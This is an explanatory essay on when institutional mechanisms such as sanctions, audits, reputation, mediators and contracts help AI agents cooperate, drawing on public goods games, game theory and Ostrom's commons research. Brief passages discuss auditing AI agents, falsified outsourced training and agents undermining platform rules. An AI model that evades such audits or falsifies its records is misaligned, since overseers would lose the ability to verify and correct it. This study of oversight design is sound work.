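# When do institutions help AI agents cooperate? The missing general theory and how to evaluate institutional mechanisms

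## What is an institutional mechanism, and what would it mean for one to help?

Institutions are the formal and informal rules that govern how people and organisations deal with one another, such as laws, contracts, customs and the rating system of an online marketplace. Economists and political scientists have long studied how institutions help groups whose members' interests partly conflict. Computer scientists now study whether they can do the same for AI agents, which are programs that plan and act towards a goal over many steps, usually with a large language model choosing the actions. When agents with different owners share a market or a computing budget, the action that is best for each agent's owner may leave every owner worse off if all the agents take it. A rule, a penalty or a public record of past conduct can sometimes prevent this, but it can also have no effect or do the group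 more harm than good.

### The public goods game

Researchers often study the problem in a small artificial setting, the public goods game. Four players each hold 20 points and decide how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the four, whatever each put in. Two laboratory studies of punishment, *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* and *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, use these numbers.

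Each point put in the pot becomes 1.6 points, which are split equally among the four players, so each gets 0.4. A player who contributes a point therefore ends up 0.6 points worse off than if they had kept it, whatever the others do, while the other three gain 1.2 points in total. A player who contributes *c* when the whole group contributes *C* ends with 20 − *c* + 0.4*C* points.

If nobody contributes, everyone finishes with 20 points. If everyone contributes all their points, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each player finishes with 32. But if one player keeps all 20 points while the other three contribute theirs, that player finishes with 44 and the contributors finish with 24 each. A player who contributes everything while the others keep everything finishes with 8.

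This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. A player who keeps their points but still shares in the pot is free-riding. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is above 1, so that the group gains from a contribution, and below the number of players, so that the contributor loses. Here, each point contributed returns 0.4 points to the contributor. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) calls this return by its standard name, the marginal per capita return.

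People only partly follow this arithmetic. In the first wave of experiments by Alsobay and colleagues, which covered many versions of the game, participants who could not punish each other still contributed 73 per cent of their points on average. By contrast, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models consistently choose the uncooperative action in dilemmas played once. The comparison is loose, since many of the human games ran for several rounds and some allowed conversation, but it shows that how much a mechanism can help depends on how much the group already cooperates. In the four-player game, a group contributing 73 per cent already has about 28.8 points per player, so a mechanism that only raises contributions can add at most 3.2 points each, compared with 12 for a group contributing nothing.

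### What counts as an institutional mechanism

In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, North (1993) defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". He included formal rules such as laws and constitutions, informal norms, and the way a society enforces both. He distinguished these rules of the game from the players, which are organisations such as firms, political parties and universities.

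*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research that would help humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It organised the work around four capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and institutions. It included institutions as the social structure that the other three often require. It defined an institution as a system of beliefs, norms or rules that determines the game the agents are playing, and so shapes which actions they can take and what follows from those actions. An institution need not have a central authority. Members of a file-sharing network may begin by refusing files to people who share none, and the network's software may later do the same job by slowing those people's downloads.

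That definition is broad enough to include beliefs the agents happen to share, which makes it hard to say what a test should add or remove. A narrower definition is more useful for asking whether an institution works. An institutional mechanism, or institution for short, is a change to what agents can observe, do or gain in an interaction, without any change to the agents' own goals. The interaction before the change is the base game.

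Six kinds of mechanism come up again and again, and the four-player game is enough to picture each of them:

- A rule states what an agent must, may or must not do, for instance that everyone contributes at least 10 points.
- Monitoring reveals what agents did, so that players see each contribution as well as the total.
- A sanction imposes a cost on an agent because of what it did; a player who keeps all 20 points gains 12 by it, so a fine of 13 would remove the temptation.
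- Reputation systems carry an agent's record to partners it has not yet met, who can treat a known free-rider accordingly.
- A mediator is a third party to whom agents may hand over their decision, and it might announce that it will contribute everything for all four players if all four delegate to it, and nothing for anybody if one holds out.
- Under a contract, players agree beforehand on payments among themselves that depend on what each does, say 0.7 of a point to the others for every point kept, slightly more than the 0.6 that contributing costs.

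Real arrangements usually combine several of these. A fine needs monitoring, and a contract needs someone to collect the payments. Researchers also define institutional mechanisms more or less broadly. Tewolde and colleagues, who compare repeated play, reputation, mediation and contracts, consider only mechanisms that leave players free to act as they would have in the base game and that add no payoff from outside. This excludes subsidies and software that blocks contributions below 10, although both change what agents can do or gain.

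An intervention can also change the agents instead of the game. Developers can train a language model on examples of moral conduct, and users can instruct it to adopt a generous persona. Either may raise contributions while leaving the game as it was. The Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching unit *Cooperative Infrastructure* draws the same distinction when it describes reputation, norms and punishment as "not properties of individuals". *Institutional AI* (2026) draws the line differently, using a grammar of institutional statements in which a norm prescribes conduct and a rule adds an "or else", a formal sanction for non-compliance. Training an agent to behave well then corresponds to a norm, while explicit rules and sanctions that operate as the agents act supply the "or else".

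With language models, changing the game is harder to distinguish from changing the agent than it looks, because a platform's rules and an appeal to altruism both reach the agent as text. The sentence "contributions below 10 cost 5 points" describes the game, and is part of an institution if the platform actually deducts the points, whereas "You care about the group" describes the agent. An unenforced written rule is hard to place in either category, since it changes at most what the agents know about other people's expectations.

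An experimenter can still separate the two kinds of change. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) proposes a test that holds fixed the agents, their objectives, the task state and what the agents can observe, changes only one deployment rule, and attributes any resulting change in behaviour to that rule. According to the same paper, most evaluations of groups of agents vary scenarios and agents together, so nobody can tell which caused a failure.

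### Cooperation and welfare

The usual measure of success is the cooperation rate, which is how often agents choose the cooperative action or how much they contribute. It leaves out the losses the mechanism imposes on the people or agents under it. Net welfare is the agents' total payoff minus the resources spent on monitoring and punishing and the losses from being punished.

Suppose that in the four-player game the average contribution is 4 points, so the average payoff is 20 − 4 + 1.6 × 4, or 22.4. The players are then allowed to punish one another after each round, and the average contribution rises to 14. The average payoff is now 28.4 before subtracting the points lost through punishment. But each player spends 2 points on punishing, and each point spent removes 3 from another player, so the average player loses 2 points by punishing and 6 by being punished.

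| | Average contribution | Payoff before sanction costs | Sanction costs | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without sanctions | 4 | 22.4 | 0 | 22.4 |
| With sanctions | 14 | 28.4 | 8 | 20.4 |

The cooperation rate has risen from 20 to 70 per cent, but the players are 2 points a head worse off than before. They have barely more than the 20 points each they would have had if nobody had contributed.

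The same sanctions, at the same price per penalty, can help or harm the group depending on how much the players use them and how strongly they respond to them. In the example, each extra point of average contribution adds 0.6 to the average payoff, and each point the average player spends on punishing takes away 4. The 10 extra points of contribution are therefore worth 6, and the group breaks even if players spend 1.5 points each. If they spent 1 point each, they would end with 24.4, which is 2 more than without sanctions. If contributions had risen to 20, players would have ended with 24 even at the original spending of 2 points, which is also a gain.

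Human experiments show the same divergence. Alsobay and colleagues found that punishment raised contributions on average, but its effect on group earnings ranged from a 43 per cent improvement to a 44 per cent reduction, depending on the setting. They measured earnings on a scale from the result of total free-riding to that of full cooperation.

An average can also hide who loses most. Suppose all four players, A, B, C and D, contributed 4 before and ended with 22.4 each. Now each contributes 14 and spends 2 points on punishing. A, B and C all punish D, and D punishes A. D finishes with 8.4, A with 20.4, and B and C with 26.4 each. The average is still 20.4, but B and C have more than before and would presumably vote to keep the arrangement. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes utilitarian welfare, the sum of everyone's payoffs, from egalitarian welfare, the lowest payoff. In this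 example, the sum falls from 89.6 to 81.6 and the lowest payoff from 22.4 to 8.4.

Neither measure accounts for effects on anyone outside the game. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of sellers who collude on prices, cooperating very well at the buyers' expense. An institution's survival is also poor evidence that it raises welfare for anyone but its makers. North held that formal rules usually serve the interests of those with the bargaining power to create them, and that social efficiency is at best a by-product.

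A mechanism helps the agents inside the game if their net welfare with it is higher than the same agents would have had in the base game without it.

### What a general theory would have to predict

Someone deciding whether to introduce a mechanism wants to know its effect beforehand. A general theory would predict the sign and size of that effect from a description of the mechanism, the situation and the agents, without a trial. The sign matters because, as the sanctions example shows, the same mechanism can raise or lower welfare. The size matters because mechanisms cost money to build and run, and because a designer usually has several to choose from. To be general, the theory would have to cover contracts and reputation systems as well as fines, and apply to agents that weren't used to develop it.

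Explaining a result afterwards is much easier than predicting it. If sanctions fail, one can say that they were too weak to deter anybody, or so harsh that they provoked retaliation. But if the same account could also have explained success, it did not predict the failure.

There is a good example of real prediction for one mechanism, punishment in public goods games. Researchers have written more than 2,500 papers on it without establishing when it improves welfare, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). Alsobay and colleagues turned the question into a forecasting task. They described each game by 14 features, such as the number of players and rounds, fitted statistical models to a first wave of experiments, and used the models to forecast 20 new ones. Each forecast predicted how well groups would do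 with punishment, given the game's features and how well groups had done without it.

The best model reached an R² of 0.53. On this scale 1 is perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average result from the first wave. The pooled forecasts of 53 academics scored 0.02, and those of 500 laypeople 0.05. (Only six of the academics had published on public goods games; the rest came from a platform for forecasting social science results.)

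This is the right kind of prediction, made in advance and in numbers, but its scope is limited. The mechanism was always punishment by fellow players. The participants came from two online recruitment services, and the study held population characteristics constant, so the model has no variables describing the players. The model also requires data on how groups fare without punishment, which someone has to collect first. Finally, 20 games is a small sample, and the 95 per cent interval for the model's advantage over the academics just includes zero.

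We have reason to expect the missing input, the agents, to matter a good deal. North argued that people act on incomplete information and on mental models that are often wrong. If so, a correct list of the incentives is not enough to predict what they will do. *Institutional Red-Teaming* claims that in AI systems, changing only the population of agents while keeping the rule fixed changes how safely the system behaves. Dafoe and colleagues had already listed prediction as an open problem in 2020, calling for algorithms that could forecast which norms would have the best properties.

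### Why the question matters for AI agents

Whoever runs a platform for AI agents can set its rules but not the goals of the agents that use it. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) describe this division of control in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. In their account, each agent pursues its own interests or those of its user, and may comply with the platform's aims, ignore them or undermine them. The platform determines which actions it permits, what information is visible, how it settles conflicts and what follows from a violation. These powers nearly match the definition of an institutional mechanism given above. An alternative is to make the agents more altruistic, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that this depends on users and model providers being willing to do it. A user whose agent benefits from free-riding has little reason to make it more altruistic.

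It is also unclear how much of the human experience with institutions carries over to AI agents. *Institutional AI* argues that human institutions draw on moral commitment, emotion and concern for reputation as well as formal sanctions, whereas governing AI agents has to rely on explicit mechanisms alone. That may be too strong, because the Cooperative AI Foundation's unit cites an experiment in which agents running on Claude, Anthropic's language model, received information about others' past behaviour and eventually began to treat others according to how they had treated third parties, which is called indirect reciprocity.

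How much control anyone has depends on where the agents interact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation runs all the agents, as a company might in its claims department, and can change both the agents and the rules. In the second, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. None of them can control the whole system alone, and failures arise from their misaligned incentives. In the third, the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and any institution has to grow out of public infrastructure and collective action.

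## What does game theory guarantee, and what does it leave undetermined?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its main tool for prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. If the four-player game is played only once, everyone keeps all their points in the only equilibrium. In theory, a mechanism can create another equilibrium in which the agents cooperate, and for several mechanisms the conditions are easy to calculate.

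### Repeating the game

In the prisoner's dilemma, the smallest social dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, and after each round there is a chance δ that they will play another. Both follow a strategy known as grim trigger, which is to cooperate until somebody defects and then to defect forever. A player who defects now gains 1 point, because they get 3 instead of 2, but loses 1 point in every later round, because they get 1 instead of 2. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

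δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

If δ is 0.8, the players can expect four more rounds, and cooperating earns 10 points in total while defecting earns 7. If δ is 0.25, cooperating earns 2.67 and defecting earns 3.33.

No harsher threat could lower the threshold, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 point per round whatever the other does. The threat is also credible, since a player who expects the other to defect does best by defecting too. But it works only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they know the game ends after round 10, both will defect in that round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

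The threshold depends on the game and equals the one-off gain from defecting divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in each later round. In the four-player public goods game, a player who keeps all 20 points gains 12 at once and then loses 12 per round as everyone's payoff falls from 32 to 20, so the threshold is again 1/2. With 100 players and the same multiplier, a defector gains 19.68 and the threshold rises to about 0.62.

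### Auditing the players

An outside authority can deter violations even in a game played once. Suppose an agent gains *g* by breaking a rule, the authority audits it with probability *a*, and a violator who is caught pays a fine *F*. An audit may miss the violation, so the calculation also needs checkability, *c*, the chance that an inspection identifies a violation that has occurred. A violator expects to lose *a* × *c* × *F*, so a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about its average payoff, has no reason to break the rule when

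*a* × *c* × *F* ≥ *g*.

Take a rule that everyone in the four-player game must contribute all 20 points. Breaking it gains 12. If the authority audits 10 per cent of the time, the fine has to be at least this large:

| Checkability | Smallest fine that deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 240 |
| 0.1 | 1,200 |
| 0 | No fine is large enough |

When checkability is zero, the expected penalty is zero however large the fine, and more frequent audits don't help either.

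Even when checkability is above zero, the fine needed may be more than an agent can pay. If the authority can take only the 44 points that a lone free-rider ends up with, *a* × *c* has to be at least 12/44, or about 27 per cent. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which studies audits of agents who game an algorithm's decisions, derives the same kind of threshold for audits that the authority commits to and the agents can observe. If the audits are hidden, agents respond to their own estimate of the audit rate, which may differ from the true one. If they believe that a 10 per cent audit rate is 5 per cent, the fine has to be twice as large to deter them.

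The condition changes a little if a violator who is caught also forfeits the gain. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to check outsourced training of language models, shows that the fine must then exceed the gain multiplied by (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the overall chance of detection. With *p* at 10 per cent and a gain of 12, the fine must exceed 108 instead of 120. The paper also calculates that the required penalty, as a multiple of the gain, falls as more items are falsified. If an auditor samples 10 items out of 200, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain to deter someone who falsifies one item, but only 1.45 times to deter someone who falsifies ten. These figures assume that the auditor can collect the penalty, and the paper's experiments did not measure deterrence.

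False alarms make deterrence harder. If an audit wrongly flags an honest player with probability *f*, honest players are sometimes fined too, and the condition becomes *a* × (*c* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *g*. With 10 per cent audits, checkability of 0.5 and false alarms at 0.1, the fine has to be 300, and each honest player loses an average of 3 points per round to wrongful fines. An inspector who flags honest and dishonest players equally often deters nobody, even if the inspector catches half the violators.

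### One theorem for four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues combined known results about repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts in a single theorem. If a game has an equilibrium, such as everyone defecting, and another outcome that every player strictly prefers to it, the players can obtain the preferred outcome's payoffs in equilibrium under any of the four mechanisms. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough.

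The proof uses the same idea each time. The players' strategies lead to the preferred outcome, and if anybody deviates, everyone falls back on the equilibrium of the base game. Since the fallback is already an equilibrium, the threat is credible. In the prisoner's dilemma it works as follows:

- Under repetition, the players use grim trigger.
- Under reputation, players meet new partners each round and label everyone "good" at the start. A player becomes "bad" by defecting when their partner is good. Everyone cooperates if both players are good and otherwise defects, so punishing a bad partner doesn't damage the punisher's own label.
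- A mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of a single player who delegates alone. Delegating gives each player 2, while holding out gives at most 1.
- Under a contract, each cooperator collects 2 points from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each has 2. A player who defects on a cooperator keeps 3 − 2 = 1, and the cooperator has 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

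Under the reputation strategy, labeling a partner who has defected requires knowing whether the partner's victim was labeled good at the time, which depends on the victim's own history, and so on. The full theorem therefore requires records that include partners' partners. If players see only their partner's own record, or only the last few rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove the weaker result that the cooperative outcome is still a Nash equilibrium, but it may depend on threats that the players would not want to carry out. For example, with a memory of three rounds and δ at 0.8, a player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point and loses at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95.

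The theorem also assumes that the players know the payoffs, observe actions correctly and choose their best responses. The mediator must follow its announced plan, someone must collect the contract payments, and all of this must be free. The theorem doesn't cover outcomes that raise the total payoff but leave one player worse off than in the fallback.

Cooperation is possible under these conditions, but universal defection is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. A player who cooperates with partners who always defect gets 0 instead of 1, and a player who expects everyone else to reject a contract gains nothing by accepting it. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one mechanism to another, although language models in the same paper's experiments cooperated far more under some than under others.

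Tewolde and colleagues list three mechanisms that cannot solve a social dilemma among self-interested players: non-binding conversation before the game, letting one player commit to a strategy first, and a third party who recommends actions. They fail because defecting is still the better choice whatever the others do. Small procedural details can also matter. The same paper cites a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that payments which players promise unilaterally do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The contracts above differ in that they take effect only if all the players accept them.

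### Too many equilibria

Folk theorems show that in a repeated game, if players are likely enough to meet again, almost any feasible set of average payoffs can be sustained in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1. Suppose B cooperates every round and A defects every third round. A averages 2.33 points and B averages 1.33, but B still does better than the 1 point per round it would get if both fell back on mutual defection. The same repeated game can therefore support equal cooperation, exploitation or no cooperation at all.

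The outcome may not even benefit anyone. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, made this point about punishment. For example, a group might expect each member to burn 5 points per round, impose a 6-point fine on anyone who refuses, and punish members who fail to impose the fine. Members lose less by burning the points than by refusing, so everyone burns them. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, likewise found that norms that lower both individual and group payoffs can persist in a stable equilibrium.

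Payoffs alone rarely determine which equilibrium a group will play, a problem called equilibrium selection. Roger Myerson, one of the economists who developed the theory of institutional design, thinks this indeterminacy correctly describes institutions. In *Fundamental theory of institutions* (2009), he calls a set of rules enforceable if each player does best by following them whenever everyone else does. Many incompatible sets of rules can meet that test in the same society. His example is a constitution written on parchment. Anyone could write a rival constitution on a larger piece, but people punish those who act on the rival one because they expect others to treat the original as valid. Culture and tradition create that expectation by making one option stand out as a focal point.

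If Myerson is right, predicting how agents will behave requires knowing what they expect of one another, as well as the written rules and the payoffs. Two groups with identical rules may behave differently because their histories differ. A designer can partly avoid this problem by planning for the worst case. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies assuming that agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. This gives a guarantee, but the auditor may spend more on protection than it needed to.

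### Who pays for enforcement?

In practice, someone has to give something up to punish, though the discussion so far has assumed that punishment happens whenever the strategy requires it. Suppose that D gains 12 points by keeping all 20 in the four-player game, and that each point another player spends on punishment removes 3 from D. Cancelling D's gain takes 4 points. If D then contributes everything in the next round, A, B and C each receive 8 more points. If A spent all 4 points on the punishment, A is ahead by 4, while B and C are each ahead by 8. A may still be willing to punish, but would prefer B or C to do it.

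This is second-order free-riding, which means benefiting from punishment that others pay for. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that when the private benefit of punishing exceeds its cost, punishment may spread at first but can become only modestly common. In larger groups, the private benefit can disappear. With 100 players and the same multiplier, cancelling a free-rider's gain costs 6.56 points, while the contribution it secures in the next round is worth only 0.32 points to each of the other players. Players could punish those who fail to punish, but that is also costly, so they may again leave it to others.

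Human beings nevertheless punish people they will never meet again. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, call this an evolutionary puzzle because earlier models predicted that altruistic cooperation among unrelated people would be stable only in small groups. One possible explanation is that people punish together. In a later model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, described in Scientific American, players punish only when enough others are ready to join, and each punisher's loss more than halves when their number doubles. If the loss falls with the square of the number, a lone punisher loses 4 points, while two punishers lose 1 point each. Whether this solves the problem depends on how the agents coordinate.

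Hiring a specialist enforcer changes the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose an auditor loses 1 point per audit, gains 10 for each violation found, and decides each time whether to inspect. If everyone complied, the auditor would only lose points by inspecting and would stop, and violating would then become profitable. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* notes that inspection without commitment becomes a game of this kind, in which both sides randomise. If an audit has a 0.5 chance of detecting a violation when there is one (its checkability), the auditor breaks even when 20 per cent of agents violate the rule, because 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1. The fine isn't in that equation, so a larger fine lets the auditor inspect less often but leaves the violation rate at 20 per cent.

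The enforcer may also be dishonest. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) rejected the common claim that Nash equilibria enforce themselves. An equilibrium only rules out profitable deviations to strategies that the model includes, which are usually the legal ones. People play what he called the true game, in which they can also cheat, bribe and falsify. In the mediation example, a player might forge the other player's delegation message.

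Deterring a corrupt official requires much the same calculation as deterring a free-rider. Myerson reports that the rewards an official expects for honest service must be worth at least the profit from abusing the office divided by the chance of discovery. If a bribe is worth 50 points and the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, the official must stand to lose at least 250 points. But rewards that large make the post valuable, so whoever judges the official may gain by convicting an honest official and selling the post to somebody else.

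This chain need not be endless. In Hurwicz's example of three guards, the first guards the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Voters can also remove corrupt supervisors, some officials are honest by conviction, and some enforcement needs no guards, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. He concludes that enforcement is sometimes possible, depending on who the participants are and what they value. He suggests Prohibition in the United States as a case where enforcement was not possible.

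### Impossibility results

The mechanisms above deal mainly with hidden or undesirable actions, but designers may also need information that only the participants have, such as how much each values a shared service. Someone who expects to pay according to their stated benefit has a reason to understate it. Myerson describes a 1972 proof by Hurwicz that, even for private goods, no mechanism can guarantee three things together across a broad range of preferences: that honesty is the best policy, that the result is efficient, and that everyone ends up at least as well off as they would without trading.

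Green and Laffont proved in the 1970s that no procedure for choosing public projects can always do three things: make honesty best for each participant whatever the others report, approve a project exactly when its total benefit exceeds its cost, and balance its budget. Suppose four owners consider a service that costs 40 points, split equally, and is worth 25 to A and 8 to each of the others. They should buy it, because the total benefit is 49. A known procedure makes honesty optimal by charging A for the loss A's report causes the others, which is 2 each, or 6 in total. Those 6 points have to leave the group, because if B, C and D shared them, each could gain by understating the service's value to increase A's charge. The owners therefore buy the service but lose 6 of its 9 points of net benefit.

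Myerson and Satterthwaite proved a similar result for trade in 1983. A buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, and the two ranges of possible values overlap. Without an outside subsidy, no procedure can ensure all at once that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more, that both are willing to take part, and that both do best by being honest. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, then under the best unsubsidised procedure they trade only when the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does.

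The impossibility results do not contradict the theorem of Tewolde and colleagues, which assumes that all the players know the payoffs. They also depend on the designer's requirement that honesty be each participant's best choice whatever the others do. Hurwicz points to a mechanism by Groves and Ledyard that drops this requirement and has participants submit numbers within set limits, without having to reveal their preferences. With three or more participants, its Nash equilibria are efficient, but agents achieve that efficiency only if they can find the equilibrium.

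### What a designer would have to know

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts with a desired result and looks for the best rules for producing it (Nobel Prize, *Mechanism design theory*). Hurwicz separates the environment (the participants' preferences, resources and technology) from the mechanism (the permitted moves and their consequences). Given a full description of both, and rational agents, the theory can predict which outcomes are equilibria. Sometimes there is only one. For example, once the contract in the prisoner's dilemma is in force, cooperating is always the better choice, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. *Institutional AI* applies this approach to AI agents, proposing sanctions and rewards that would make compliance the best choice in every context.

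The reply is correct for games that someone has fully specified. In practice, a designer lacks some or all of these inputs:

| Input | What depends on it | Why it is hard to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's gain from defecting | The size of fines and contract payments, and the threshold for δ | Owners may have reason to misreport it |
| Every action open to the agents | Whether the modelled game is the true game | Agents may find moves that the designer overlooked |
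| Checkability and the false-alarm rate | Whether any fine can deter | Measuring them requires cases in which the truth is already known |
| Agents' beliefs about audits and each other | Deterrence and equilibrium selection | Beliefs depend on history and are not written in the rules |
| How the agents make decisions | Whether they respond to incentives as predicted | They may make mistakes or care about other agents |
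| The enforcers' costs and temptations | Whether anyone carries out the sanctions | Enforcers may hide them |

Even one of these inputs, checkability, can be difficult to achieve. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists five conditions for a defensible verdict on an AI agent. An auditor must be able to recover the action, know its context, test it against the policy, trace who was responsible and trust that nobody has altered the record. If each condition held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59 per cent of the time.

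It is also hard to tell in advance which rules an automated checker can handle. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested a screening method on 173 conditions drawn from the EU AI Act. The method built a check for each condition and accepted it only if the check fully agreed with a reference judge on new cases. It accepted 43 conditions, and 79.1 per cent of those decisions were correct. But for 16 of the 43, the judge's verdict never varied, so agreement was easy. On the other 27, the method was right 66.7 per cent of the time, against a base rate of 62.2 per cent. The method measured whether a check gave reproducible answers, not whether it could detect a violation.

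An error of this kind can reverse the predicted effect of an institution. Suppose the designer of the four-player game assumes checkability of 0.59, audits 10 per cent of the time and sets a fine of 204, just enough to deter free-riding. The designer predicts that everyone will contribute and end with 32 points. If checkability is really 0.3 and the players know it, the expected penalty is only 6.1, less than the 12 they gain by free-riding. Everyone then keeps their points and pays the occasional fine, ending with an average of 13.9 if the fines leave the group, compared with 20 without the institution.

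## Why did field studies of shared resources yield design principles and no predictive theory?

People who share a forest or an irrigation canal often know things an outside designer would have to guess, such as how much each of them takes and whom they can trust to keep watch. Forests, canals, fisheries and pastures are common-pool resources, which means that it is hard to keep people from using them and that whatever one person takes is no longer available to the others. A herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps all the income from it but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing. Each herder therefore gains by taking too much, just as each player in the public goods game gains by giving too little.

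In 1968 Garrett Hardin argued that users would ruin shared resources unless the state controlled them or private owners took them over. Many scholars held similar views until the 1980s, according to *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010). The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University then built a database of case studies, recording the rules in use, the amounts harvested and the condition of each resource. They wanted to know which rules worked best, but found that the long-lasting arrangements had no specific rules in common.

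In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom therefore looked for more general features. She used the same set of variables to compare 14 cases that other researchers had described. The users of these fisheries, irrigation systems, pastures and forests had tried to manage them, with varying success. *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability* (Agrawal, 2002) reports that seven of her eight design principles were present in all the robust arrangements, and that the eighth applied to more complex ones.

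### The eight principles

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules on taking suit local conditions, and what users receive is in proportion to what they put in.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and the users' behaviour, and the monitors either are users or answer to them.
5. Penalties for breaking the rules depend on how serious the offence is and on its context.
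6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, small groups manage their own part within larger organisations that handle what the parts share.

The irrigation communities that Cox studied in the Taos Valley of New Mexico, called acequias, show several of these principles working together. When water is plentiful, members receive water and owe maintenance in proportion to the land they own. When water is scarce, they change the rule so that everyone gets enough to survive.

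The farmers irrigate one section of the system at a time, so neighbours see anyone who takes water out of turn. Monitoring is therefore a by-product of farming. If neighbours see nearly every violation, a fine slightly larger than the value of the stolen water is enough to deter theft. Communities have long taken disputes with each other to outside courts, and agreements more than 100 years old still govern how they share water.

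An acequia's rules would not necessarily work elsewhere, and Ostrom emphasised that her principles were not a blueprint. They leave most of the design open, including the size of the first fine (principle 5) and which rules suit which conditions (principle 2).

### Testing the principles

Cox and colleagues gathered 91 studies published after Ostrom's book and rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how strongly each supported the principles. The average rating was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, while each of the three kinds of empirical study averaged 3.5 or more, so the criticism came mainly from the theoretical studies.

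They also coded 77 individual cases from the more detailed studies, recording whether the users had managed the resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present. They split three of the principles in two, which made 11 conditions. If a study did not mention a condition, they left it blank, so each row below covers a different subset of the cases.

| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
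|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries of the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
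| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Right to organise recognised | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every condition was associated with success, and the association was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for all except nested layers. This is real support for Ostrom's principles because the studies appeared after she had stated them. The 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them about as strongly as the 60 that did, so the researchers are unlikely to have simply found what she had told them to look for.

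Accountable monitors had the strongest link with success on Cox and colleagues' measure of association, and only one of the 28 cases with them failed. Having monitors of some kind was less reliable, with failures in 10 of 42 cases. Seven of the 20 cases with graduated sanctions failed. A sanction may also exist only on paper. In one study from Maharashtra, India, three communities had graduated penalties for misusing their forests, but only the successful community applied them strictly.

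Success in this table means how well the users managed the resource. It does not measure net welfare, because it does not subtract what they spent on guards and fines. The coding also relied on descriptions by the original authors, who already knew how each case had turned out, so a forest's rules may have looked well suited to local conditions partly because the forest was thriving.

*Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) examined which combinations of conditions are associated with success. It recoded 69 of the cases and counted a case as successful only if the resource had not deteriorated and the users had no problems with conflict or trust. Successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the 11 conditions, and unsuccessful ones had 4.3. The paper's text reports a success rate of 100 per cent for cases with 10 or 11 conditions, but its breakdown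 gives 86 per cent for irrigation and 83 per cent for forestry.

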